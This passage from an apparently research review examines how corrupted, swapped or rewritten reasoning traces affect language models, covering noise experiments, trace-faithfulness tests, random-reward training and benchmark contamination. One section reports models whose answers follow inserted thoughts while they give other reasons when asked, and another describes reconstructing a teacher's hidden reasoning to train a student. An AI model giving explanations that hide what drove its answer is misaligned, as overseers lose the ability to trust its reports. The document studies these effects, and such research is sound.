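The effect of difficulty helps connect this study with experiments on word problems. When a model can't reliably solve a problem in one pass, even from clean text, a trace could be wrong quite often and still be the better source for the answer. Puduppully and colleagues' model trained on answers alone, for example, solved 24.7% of problems with 15 operations. The arithmetic chains are easy to solve without the step, because there are only 9,409 possible products of two numbers below 97 and the training data contains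 about 200 examples of each. The thresholds of a few per cent therefore shouldn't be applied to long derivations, where a model may not be able to skip the steps at all.

### How the method changes during training

The method a model uses can also change during training. With 1% problem noise and 10% step noise, Wang and colleagues found four phases. The table shows how the model would respond to the problem 2 × 9 − 19 followed by the wrong step 55 − 19. The last column gives the calculated lowest average loss on the answer that each method allows at these noise levels.

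| Phase | Source of the answer | Response to the example | Accuracy (%) | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | None yet; the model learns where operators and arrows go | – | – | – |
| Stepwise | The step | 36 | About 90 | 0.77 |
| Mixed | Both, when they agree | Nearly equal probability for all 97 numbers | About 90 | 0.49 |
| Skip-step | The problem | 96 | About 99 | 0.10 |

In the mixed phase, the model's uncertainty rises temporarily, although its training loss keeps falling. This can happen because the loss penalizes confident mistakes more than uncertain ones. A well-calibrated stepwise model gives each number other than its preferred answer a probability of about 0.1%, so it adds 6.9 to the loss whenever the step is wrong. Spreading the probability evenly adds only 4.6. The model is no more accurate than before, but it is less confident when the problem and the step conflict.

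Wang and colleagues call this implicit self-verification. They found that the network's hidden states for consistent and inconsistent chains grew further apart during the mixed phase, then closer again as skip-step reasoning took over. But the model never writes a correction, and the separation shrinks just as the model becomes most accurate, so this is at most a first step toward the checking that reasoning models do in words.

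Not every model went through all the phases. With 10% problem noise and 1% step noise, the model stayed stepwise, the better method at those levels. With both at 10%, the model ended in the mixed phase. Wang and colleagues suggest that it was stuck there, since its predictions were still far from the best possible. When the problem and the step disagree at these noise levels, each is right 47% of the time, so the best prediction would divide most of the probability between two answers instead of spreading it over all 97.

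The timing of the switches also changed when the researchers drew new training sets with the same noise levels, and some models ended in a different phase. A five-layer model moved to skip-step reasoning so quickly that its uncertainty never visibly rose, although the rise reappeared when the researchers increased the modulus to 113. The order of the phases is therefore better established than any particular threshold.

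The researchers infer that long supervised fine-tuning may make traces less faithful. In their experiments, this happened when the steps were noisier than the problems, so the result is a reason to worry about training for many epochs on poor traces, but not about long training in general.

Their last experiment shows how an intervention test can mislead. They used problems of the form (a − b) × c modulo 38, with a step of the form d × c, and looked separately at cases where c is 0, 2 or 19, values they expected to offer a shortcut to the answer. In these cases, more answers stayed the same when they replaced d. But if c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever d is, and if c is 19, it depends only on whether d is odd or even. Averaged over the three values, even a model that followed every step correctly would keep its answer about half the time. An unchanged answer is evidence that a model ignored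 its trace only if using the altered trace would have changed the answer.

### Errors that spread through a trace

The noise in these chains is local, because a wrong number in the step doesn't affect the answer that follows it in the training data. An earlier study, Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, compared local errors with ones that spread. They call local errors *static noise* and spreading errors *dynamic noise*. The pens problem illustrates the difference:

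| Noise | Trace |
|---|---|
| None | 4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 9 = 39. |
| Static | 4 × 12 = 58. 48 − 9 = 39. |
| Dynamic | 4 × 12 = 58. 58 − 9 = 49. |

Static noise altered digits in a correct trace after it had been generated. Dynamic noise altered numbers while a program was still doing the calculation, so every later step used the wrong values.

They fine-tuned Pythia-410m, an open model with 410 million parameters, on 20,000 traces for each task. The model learned to add numbers of up to ten digits perfectly even when static noise had altered 70% of the digits in every trace, but it learned nothing at 90%. If altering a digit always means replacing it with a different one, altering 90% of them makes the digits completely random, as in Li and colleagues' fully randomised traces. Finding the median of a list was more sensitive to static noise, partly because its traces left out the working for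 some divisions.

Dynamic noise was much more harmful. Above 30% noise, the model couldn't reliably learn the division it needed to find a median, and above 50%, the noise destroyed performance on every task. Havrilla and Iyer suggest that a model can look back at several earlier steps, so it doesn't depend on any one of them. Local errors leave enough correct steps to look back at, but a spreading error corrupts everything after it.

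The percentages for static and dynamic noise aren't comparable. If each new number has a 50% chance of being altered and a result depends on five of them, only about 3% of such results are error-free, whereas 70% static noise leaves about 30% of the digits intact. Dynamic noise also made some traces much longer and put wrong final answers in the training data. A fairer test would match the share of wrong values across the two kinds of noise and keep the final answers correct.

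The two kinds of noise should also affect a model's use of its trace differently. Static noise makes each step an unreliable guide to the next, which favours relying on the problem instead. With dynamic noise, most steps still follow from the ones before, even though the result is wrong, so a model could learn to follow its trace closely and arrive at wrong answers. Havrilla and Iyer measured only accuracy, so their results can't confirm this.

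They also deleted lines from the addition traces. Accuracy fell to about 60% when they deleted three quarters of the lines from every trace, but was 91% when they deleted every line.

### Tests on larger models

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on a larger model in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*. They fine-tuned the reasoning model OLMo-3-7B-Think on traces swapped between three tasks, keeping the correct answers. Questions about alternating binary strings came with reasoning about dates, questions about dates with reasoning about the largest island on a map, and questions about islands with reasoning about binary strings. Each task had 5,000 training examples. They picked tasks on which another model, Qwen3-4B, scored below 20% without a trace and above 90% with one.

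They then changed the fine-tuned model's traces in three ways and measured how much less likely its original answer became. One test removed the trace, one paraphrased it, and one replaced it with irrelevant reasoning of the same length. For the first and third tests, the score is

(log p − log p′) ÷ −(log p + log p′)

where p is the probability of the answer after the original trace and p′ its probability after the change. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the score is 0.91. If it doesn't change, the score is 0. By the independence argument, a model trained on swapped traces should score near 0 when one irrelevant trace replaces another.

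Liu and colleagues report that their scores distinguished this model from others, including one trained on clean traces and one trained on traces written in a code. This is some evidence that after training on swapped traces, a 7-billion-parameter model's answers no longer depend on what its traces contain. But the scores track whichever answer the model gave, right or wrong, so a model that can no longer solve the task and gives the same wrong answer every time would also appear to ignore its trace. The scores therefore need to be read together with accuracy.

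For the other corruptions, the question appears to be untested in larger models. Yu and colleagues, for instance, report the accuracy of models trained on wrong-answer traces, but not what happens when someone edits the traces those models write. Li and colleagues' models trained on random digits would also be worth testing. If those models write mostly correct numbers, their answers may depend on the trace as much as the answers of a model trained on clean traces do.

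Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* They trained Qwen3-4B on problems whose traces sometimes began with a wrong step, and rewarded only correct final answers. On 100 new problems whose traces also began with a wrong step, the model solved 24%, compared with 19% for a model trained the same way without wrong steps and 20% for the untrained model. The higher score fits the idea that practice with bad steps makes a model less dependent on them, but each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

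Training with outcome reward may weaken the link between trace and answer even when the traces are uncorrupted. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that inserts counterfactual reasoning into models' traces, found that supervised fine-tuning mostly preserved faithfulness. Adding reinforcement learning lowered faithfulness scores from 60 to 46 in one model family and from 61 to 51 in another.

Training can also aim to make the answer depend more on the trace. *CASE* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on data that includes counterfactual traces, then blocking the answer from attending directly to the instruction. Information from the instruction must therefore pass through the trace, which prevents the simplest form of skip-step reasoning.

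### Inserting text into ordinary models' traces

Ordinary reasoning models can be very sensitive to the content of their traces. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein. The researchers inserted a sentence at the start of the trace, written as if it were the model's own thought, giving a reason to leave that item out. Some reasons were plausible, such as the misuse of Einstein's name by pseudoscientific groups, and others were extreme, such as a hatred of humans. The table shows the percentage of responses that still included the item.

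| Model | No insertion | Plausible reason | Extreme reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 43.6 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 13.9 | 7.8 |

These traces clearly influenced the answers. When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models usually gave some other reason. But the requests have no single correct answer, so nothing in them contradicts the inserted sentence, whereas in a mathematics problem the model can check a wrong step against the question.

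Reasoning models often recover from errors on such problems. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the traces of nine open models on problems that all nine could solve. They inserted wrong steps, invented facts, random characters and unrelated text, among other changes, and let the models continue. Most models, especially the larger ones, still reached the right answer in most cases.

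This doesn't mean that these models ignored their traces. They often responded with phrases such as "wait" and wrote much more, sometimes more than tripling the length of the trace. A model that writes out a correction is using its trace, even though its final answer stays the same. By contrast, the models of Wang and colleagues had to answer immediately after the altered step, so they couldn't correct it.

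How much a model depends on its trace also varies with the difficulty of the task. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step in correct traces from Gemma-2-9B-IT, removed the steps after it and let the model continue. The altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The model's ordinary accuracy on these benchmarks was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, respectively.

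Some of this difference could have arisen because the researchers altered numbers on GSM8K and verbal claims on the other two. But when they altered numbers in multistep arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard, the error carried through in 64.5% of cases. The small transformers also relied more on the written step when the problem was harder to solve without it.

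## Raw reasoning or readable summaries as training data

Tidying a trace for readers can also remove information. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, from the research group behind the maze experiments, trained four models on raw output from DeepSeek-R1, on summaries of it, on explanations written after the fact, and on short traces that a program had built to be correct. Raw output gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models, although readers found it the hardest to follow. The program's traces were the easiest to follow but helped least.

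### Several traces for one question

The main dataset, CoTemp QA, has 3,798 training questions and 950 test questions. Each gives a list of dated statements about a person, many of them plainly false, and asks what else was true at the time of a given event. One asks which employer Stine Bosse worked for while also working for the company TDC. The answer is both Tryg and Alka.

| Trace | Contents | Approximate words |
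|---|---|---|
| Raw R1 | Compares the dates of nine other jobs with those at TDC, then considers why the question says "employer" in the singular | 270 |
| Summary | The dates at TDC, the dates of the two overlapping jobs, and the conclusion | 55 |
| Explanation after the fact | The same nine comparisons in groups, with remarks about what the user wants | 180 |
| Verified | The label "during" and the two relevant facts | 50 |
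| Incorrect | The label "mix" and a job that began after Bosse left TDC | 40 |

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries and explanations from R1's traces. A program assembled the verified traces from the dataset's labels and made the incorrect traces by choosing a wrong label and a wrong fact from the same list. Every training example ended with the correct answer.

Raw R1 traces worked best for Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, but not for Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.2-1B improved the most. Bhambri and colleagues plot these accuracies but don't give the values, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps. Their companion paper, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), reports that verified and incorrect traces gave the lowest accuracy in all four models.

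### Verified and incorrect traces

The researchers report scores for verified and incorrect traces on CoTemp, MARCO and bAbI. MARCO contains real questions that people asked the search engine Bing, along with web passages that can be used to answer them. bAbI contains short artificial stories that test skills such as counting and deduction. The table shows answer accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Student | Before training | Answers alone | Verified traces | Incorrect traces |
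|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp | Llama-3.2-1B | 7.5 | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 6.4 | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 1.7 | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 12.8 | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |

Training on verified traces clearly beat training on answers alone in only one of the seven comparisons, Qwen on MARCO, where incorrect traces kept 74% of the gain. The other six showed little or no gain to keep, so these experiments provide little evidence about how much of a trace's benefit remains when its content is wrong.

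Qwen scored 11 points higher on CoTemp when trained on incorrect traces than on verified ones, but less than 4 points higher than when trained on answers alone. The smaller gap could be chance. The CoTemp scores appear to be averages over four question types, one with only 87 test questions, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points.

Verified traces can make a model less accurate, even though they are correct, because they start with the label for how the two periods relate, before any dates appear. They also leave out the comparison of dates that would justify the label. The trained Qwen model chose the right label only 47% of the time, and Llama-3.2-1B 39%. A student that starts with a wrong label then has to produce its answer after it, much like the small students that named an option before giving their reasons.

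An incorrect trace carries more information than a swapped one, because it names a fact from the right list, and in training that fact never contains the answer. To write such traces reliably, a student has to recognise the relevant fact and avoid it. But by the study's measure, students trained on incorrect CoTemp traces still named the right fact in 57% to 75% of cases. This is hard to reconcile with their training data, so the measure may be lenient.

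### Correct traces before wrong answers

Bhambri and colleagues emphasise that a wrong answer often followed a correct trace. Their figures are presumably shares of the correct traces, because as shares of all test questions they would add up to more than 100% with the correct answers on MARCO. If so, they can be compared with each student's overall error rate after training on verified traces.

| Dataset | Student | Wrong answers after a correct trace (%) | Wrong answers overall (%) |
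|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp | Llama-3.2-1B | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 42.8 | 47.1 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 94.8 | 66.3 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 93.1 | 73.7 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 4.5 | 5.6 |

A correct trace made a correct answer slightly more likely on CoTemp and made almost no difference on bAbI. The small effect on CoTemp is surprising because a correct trace there contains the answer, and the student only has to copy it. On MARCO, finding the right passage apparently made a correct answer much less likely, which points to a scoring problem. An untrained Qwen model scored 0% on MARCO, so the scoring may reject good answers that are worded differently from the reference.

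The abstract reports that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems. That figure would be low whenever correct traces were rare, even if every one of them led to a correct answer. The researchers also tested for a statistical link between correct traces and correct answers in students trained on incorrect traces. They found none and concluded that the two are independent, but failing to find a link doesn't show that none exists.

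### What readers thought of the traces

For the user study, Bhambri and colleagues recruited 100 people in the United States through the website Prolific and showed each group of 25 one kind of trace. Everyone saw the same five questions with the model's answers. After each question, they rated six statements from 1 to 5, including whether they could anticipate the next step, whether they could follow each step without confusion, and whether the reasoning had major gaps. At the end, they rated how demanding the task was, how hard they had to work and how frustrated they felt.

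| Trace | Average interpretability (higher is better) | Average workload (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw R1 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Summary | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Explanation after the fact | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Verified | 4.8 | 2.5 |

Raw traces averaged 3.39 for interpretability and 4.59 for workload, and scored significantly worse than verified traces on every measure. Their interpretability score was still above the middle of the scale, so readers found them tiring but not meaningless.

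The researchers label two of the six statements "faithfulness". These cover whether the reasoning has gaps and whether it is consistent with the given facts. Readers can judge both, but neither shows whether the trace produced the answer. The questions were also easy enough to check against a short list of facts. On a hard mathematics problem, a trace that gives only the key facts might leave readers with more questions than a long one.

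### Why raw traces might teach more

The experiment doesn't support the companion paper's conclusion that the most helpful traces "need not have semantic structure". R1's trace for the Bosse question is tedious because it checks every job, but a student has to learn to do those checks. The verified trace leaves out even the dates at TDC. A student may therefore learn more from the raw trace because of its content.

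Raw traces also differ from the others in length, vocabulary and how closely they resemble the student's own writing. Length can't be the whole explanation, because summaries did better than verified traces, and the two are about equally long in the Bosse example. The training questions may also have differed, because Bhambri and colleagues kept only R1 traces that reached the right answer, while the verified traces appear to cover the full training set.

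Several comparisons could separate these explanations:

- Swapping R1's traces between questions would keep their length and vocabulary but remove their relevance.
- Rewriting them in plain prose, with every date comparison intact, would test the vocabulary.
- Adding the date comparisons to the verified traces would test whether the missing work explains their poor results.
- Training on answers alone, using only the questions that R1 got right, would provide the proper baseline.

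The tests should also include a dataset the student wasn't trained on. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), Li, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, and also tested it on a similar dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

| Training | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 |
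| Answers alone | 56.2 | 47.9 |
| The student's own correct traces | 42.6 | 52.1 |
| Revised versions of the student's traces | 58.4 | 68.6 |

On MuSiQue, training on answers alone worked much better than training on the student's own traces, but it lowered accuracy on the other dataset. For the last row, a second model corrected the student's traces against the supplied evidence, and the researchers kept the versions from which the untrained student could recover the answer. They also gave the answer extra weight in the loss, so the gain doesn't come from the traces alone. Bhambri and colleagues tested each student only on the dataset it had trained on, where the benefit of traces may be hardest to see.

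### Rewriting traces so that they teach less

Companies that sell access to reasoning models often show users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to stop competitors from training on the full trace. Ding and colleagues proposed showing the full trace instead, with the self-talk removed and conclusions placed first.

The rewriting changed little of the text. A program found close matches for 91% of the pieces of the original traces in the rewritten versions, compared with 18% in summaries.

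The rewritten traces were still worse training data than the originals for all five students, which had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Average scores on four benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science were 6 to 11 points lower. Using more rewritten traces didn't make up the difference. A 7-billion-parameter student averaged 43.6% after training on 114,000 rewritten traces, but 49.9% after training on a different set of only 17,000 original ones.

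Ding and colleagues chose to remove self-talk because of how strongly it affects training. If the student gives the correct next token a probability p, the squared size of the training signal at that position is

1 − 2p + Σq²

where the sum runs over the probabilities q of all possible tokens. The signal is close to 0 when the student is sure of the right token, and close to 2 when it is sure of a wrong one. Words such as "Hmm" and "Wait" stay hard to predict throughout training, so they have a large effect on the weights. But a large effect need not be a useful one. When Chen, Du and colleagues removed such words without reordering anything, their students ended up about as accurate. The reordering therefore probably did more of the damage.

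### Training without the teacher's trace

Summaries seem to protect a teacher's reasoning from direct copying. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, trained two students on different parts of R1's output. The final responses in the table include a short worked solution. For the "reconstructed" row, another model wrote a new trace to fit each question, summary and response. JEEBench contains physics, chemistry and mathematics problems. All scores are percentages.

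| Training data | MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B | JEEBench, Qwen2.5-7B | JEEBench, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 |
| Final responses | 61.0 | 44.0 | 21.6 | 17.2 |
| Summaries and final responses | 63.0 | 45.8 | 24.0 | 18.2 |
| Reconstructed traces | 71.8 | 50.2 | 36.3 | 24.2 |
| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 |

Compared with training on final responses, training on summaries produced only 11% to 18% of the gain from R1's own traces, while training on reconstructed traces produced 40% to 106%. A student model can therefore benefit from a long trace even if the teacher didn't use that trace to reach its answer. Neither R1's own traces nor the reconstructed ones helped Llama on programming problems.

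Summaries from a commercial model were much worse. Qwen scored 68.4% on MATH-500 after training on the final responses of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, but 19.8% when the training data also included that model's summaries of its reasoning. In a published example, the summary lists what the model plans to calculate but contains no results. A student that imitates it learns to describe steps without carrying them out, though missing or badly formatted answers probably also lowered the score.

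The success of reconstructed traces seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that traces written towards a known answer are poor training data. Their further tests suggest that showing the model the answer does much less harm if it is told to derive the answer first. With that instruction, the student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 78.9% to 90.7%, which recovered most of the loss. Shortening the traces written without the answer to match the length of the others made no difference.

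Most of the harm came from stating the answer too early. Lee and colleagues trained one student only on traces that gave the answer in the first fifth of the reasoning, and it scored 64.2%. When they deleted the one line in each trace where the answer first appeared, typically 1.4% of the text, the score rose to 88.8%. Zhang and colleagues' reconstruction model was trained on ordinary traces, which work towards an answer, so the traces it produced may not have had this problem.

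In *Stepwise-Querying*, Yu and colleagues describe a similar danger in asking a teacher to explain its answer. Suppose the problem is √((x − 1)²) = 2 and the teacher's first answer is x = 3. The teacher can explain why 3 works without finding the other solution, −1. They instead asked the teacher about each step separately, telling it to derive the step from the problem and correct any errors.

With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the teacher, explanations of the answer raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 70.9% to 72.1%. A single explanation covering all the steps raised it to 75.3%, and a separate explanation for each step raised it to 79.3%. Separate explanations also did best in every other combination of teacher, student and benchmark. They probably contain more text, so some of their advantage may come from length.

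### Which parts of a long trace help

Raw traces contain material that a student model does not need. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (Hwang, Yun and colleagues, 2026) kept only the beginning of each trace, only the end, or both with the middle cut out. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

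| Student | Training traces | Full trace | Beginning | End | Beginning and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1,000 | 73.5 | 73.7 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,000 | 63.9 | 61.0 | 57.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100,000 | 65.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100,000 | 59.0 | 58.2 | 52.7 | 60.0 |

Cutting the middle slightly improved the average in all four cases. The improvements are small, and almost nine tenths of Qwen2.5-32B's came from the 30 problems of AIME 2024. It is safer to conclude that the cut did no harm, as Jia, Reisizadeh and colleagues found when they removed the middle half of each trace. The middle often consists of repeated checks and abandoned attempts. Keeping only the end gave the worst results for every student, even though the end contains the conclusion.

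Longer traces can still be better when the extra text explains something. In *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination*, Zhao and Yan (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to judge whether one event in a text caused another. Before training, the model answered "yes" far too often, so its accuracy was 85 percentage points higher on pairs with a causal link than on pairs without one. Training on traces averaging 242 tokens reduced this gap to 60 points, 317 tokens to 35, and 482 tokens to 31. The experiment doesn't isolate length, because the longer traces contained more explanation of the passage and a different model wrote the shortest ones.

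Zhao and Yan then had the student rewrite the traces in its own words. This narrowed the gap further for the shortest traces, from 60 to 56 points, and for the longest, from 31 to 24, but widened it for medium-length traces, from 35 to 43. Zhao and Yan suggest that rewriting helps only if it doesn't make the text more surprising to the student. But average perplexity, a measure of that surprise, changed by only 0.01 in each case, which is too little to explain such different results convincingly.

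## What else could explain the high accuracy

Training on some corrupted traces preserves nearly all the benefit of clean ones, while training on others leaves a model worse off than training on no traces. The table compares the main cases by the share of the gain they retain. Li and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. Yu and colleagues trained the four smaller student models, and the table shows the average of their scores. Valmeekam and colleagues ran the maze experiments, and Puduppully and colleagues ran the experiments on synthetic word problems. All figures are percentages.

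| Task and corruption | Baseline | Baseline score | Clean traces | Corrupted traces | Gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 32B model, wrong-answer traces | Before fine-tuning | 54.2 | 66.3 | 63.1 | 73 |
| Mathematics, 32B model, 70% of digits randomised | Before fine-tuning | 54.2 | 66.3 | 62.0 | 64 |
| Mathematics, 32B model, all steps shuffled | Before fine-tuning | 54.2 | 66.3 | 56.1 | 16 |
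| Mathematics, four students, wrong-answer traces | Before fine-tuning | 15.9 | 34.4 | 33.5 | 95 |
| Wilson mazes, small model, swapped traces | Paths alone | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 | 105 |
| DFS mazes, small model, swapped traces | Paths alone | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 | 97 |
| DFS mazes, pre-trained 8B model, swapped traces | Paths alone | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 | −8 |
| Word problems with 15 operations, tokens shuffled in 30% of sentences | Answers alone | 24.7 | 98.8 | 74.9 | 68 |
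| Word problems with 15 operations, swapped traces | Answers alone | 24.7 | 98.8 | 19.9 | −6 |

The shares are hard to compare directly because they use two kinds of baseline. In the mathematics rows, the effect attributed to the traces also includes whatever the model would have learned from the answers alone.

There are at least seven possible explanations for the high shares, and they make different predictions. None of them fits every row.

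### Information that survives the corruption

If a corrupted trace works because it still contains useful information, its benefit should shrink as the corruption destroys more. This happens on word problems. On problems with 10 operations, Puduppully and colleagues' model kept 89% of the gain when they shuffled the tokens in 30% of the sentences and 78% when they shuffled half. When they shuffled three quarters, the model did worse than one trained on answers alone.

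The mathematics results fit this explanation too. A trace that ends in a wrong answer can still have mostly correct steps, and when 70% of a trace's digits are random, the correct digit is still the most likely one at each position. When every digit was random, accuracy collapsed. Swapped traces, which contain nothing about the word problem they accompany, produced no gain.

The small maze model is the exception, because it gained as much from swapped traces as from clean ones. But a trace from another maze still contains information about mazes in general. A* only moves between neighbouring cells, so a model can learn from its traces which coordinates are next to each other. The small model started with random weights and had to learn this from its training data. A pre-trained model has already learned that 4 comes after 3, which could be why swapped traces didn't help it.

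This is an inference, but researchers could easily test it by renaming the cells at random in each swapped trace. This would keep the format and length but remove the information about neighbouring cells. If the gain disappeared, it came from that information.

### Skills the model already had

A second possibility is that fine-tuning on traces draws out mathematical skill the model learned in pre-training, mainly by getting it to work through problems at length. Errors in the traces would then do little harm, because the model wouldn't be learning mathematics from them.

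This predicts that students will improve even when the training data teaches them nothing new, and students did improve when Yu and colleagues trained them only on problems they could already solve. It also predicts that training on mathematics traces will improve accuracy in other subjects. The next table shows average accuracy in per cent on tests of general knowledge, science and programming after this training.

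| Student | Before training | Correct traces | Wrong-answer traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 17.1 | 23.5 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.4 | 37.3 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7 | 34.7 | 34.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.7 | 32.2 | 31.3 |

Some of this improvement may come from a change in how the model formats its answers. Qwen2.5-7B's programming score rose from 5.6% to 29.4% after training on correct mathematics traces, and to 28.0% after training on traces with wrong answers. Mathematics traces can't have taught it that much programming, so before training it may have been writing its code in a format the test did not accept.

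Skills learned in pre-training cannot explain the results for the small maze model or the word-problem models, because these models all started from random weights. The explanation therefore applies only to pre-trained models, and the best evidence for it comes from a different kind of training.

### Reinforcement learning with random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. They replaced the usual reward for correct answers with rewards that carried little or no information about correctness. The table shows the improvement on MATH-500 in percentage points.

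| What earned a reward | Improvement |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| The right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced 74% as much improvement as correct ones. Their effects should normally cancel out, since they raise the probability of any given token as often as they lower it. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the improvement to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far training can move a probability from its earlier value.

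If the limit is 20%, positive advantages stop having any effect once a token's probability has risen from 0.02 to more than 0.024, but negative ones can still lower it. A probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, so it never reaches the limit. Overall, this strengthens habits the model already has, which for Qwen2.5-Math included reasoning in computer code.

The same rewards barely helped Llama and OLMo2 models, or made them worse. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had seen the test problems in pre-training. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models completed it word for word. The table shows the results in per cent.

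| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. One problem is to find how many integers n greater than 1 there are for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" and supplied the rest of the question and the right answer, 7.

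Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these problems, rewards for correct answers steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They concluded that random rewards help Qwen recall stored answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from the similar hypothesis that such rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieval.

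The arithmetic test is inconclusive because it asks for the exact values of long expressions, such as 8586.00036544592, and a change in reasoning style might help with competition problems but not with these. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes gains that are harder to attribute to memorised problems. An OLMo-2 model received random rewards while responding to strings of random tokens. When the prompt also contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

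The random strings contained no mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability. Some of the gain may still come from formatting, because the instruction also specified how to write the final answer.

Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, lists clipping, contamination and the strength of the original model as competing explanations. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are.

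Among the studies of corrupted traces, the contamination findings matter most for the one by Li and colleagues. Their 32-billion-parameter model belongs to the Qwen2.5 family, and three of their four tests were MATH-500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. If any long trace helps such a model recall an answer, training on clean and corrupted traces will produce more similar scores than it should. Wu and colleagues didn't test that model, so the size of this effect is unknown.

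Contamination is a less likely explanation for the other wrong-answer results. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern on AIME 2026, whose problems are newer than the student models. Their Llama student also kept most of the gain.

### Length without content

If traces help because they give the model more tokens to compute with, a swapped trace should work about as well as a clean one, and both should work better than answering directly. The small maze model fits this prediction. The pre-trained maze model and the word-problem model do not, because training on swapped traces left them slightly less accurate than models trained on answers alone, despite the extra tokens.

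*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (June 2026) tried to separate length from content in already trained models. It had each of 25 models answer the same questions many times, then paired answers that followed the same plan but differed in length by a factor of at least 1.5. Matching the plans matters because models tend to write more when they have trouble with a question, which makes length itself look harmful.

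| Models | Accuracy of longer minus shorter answers on MATH-500 (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled versions of R1 | +1.9 | +1.0 to +2.7 |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 | −1.0 to 0.0 |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 | −1.6 to +2.3 |

Where longer answers did better, the extra text tended to consist of checks on results. Restating or elaborating on a step made no difference. Another language model classified which answers followed the same plan, but the pattern for reasoning models held when a second model repeated the classification.

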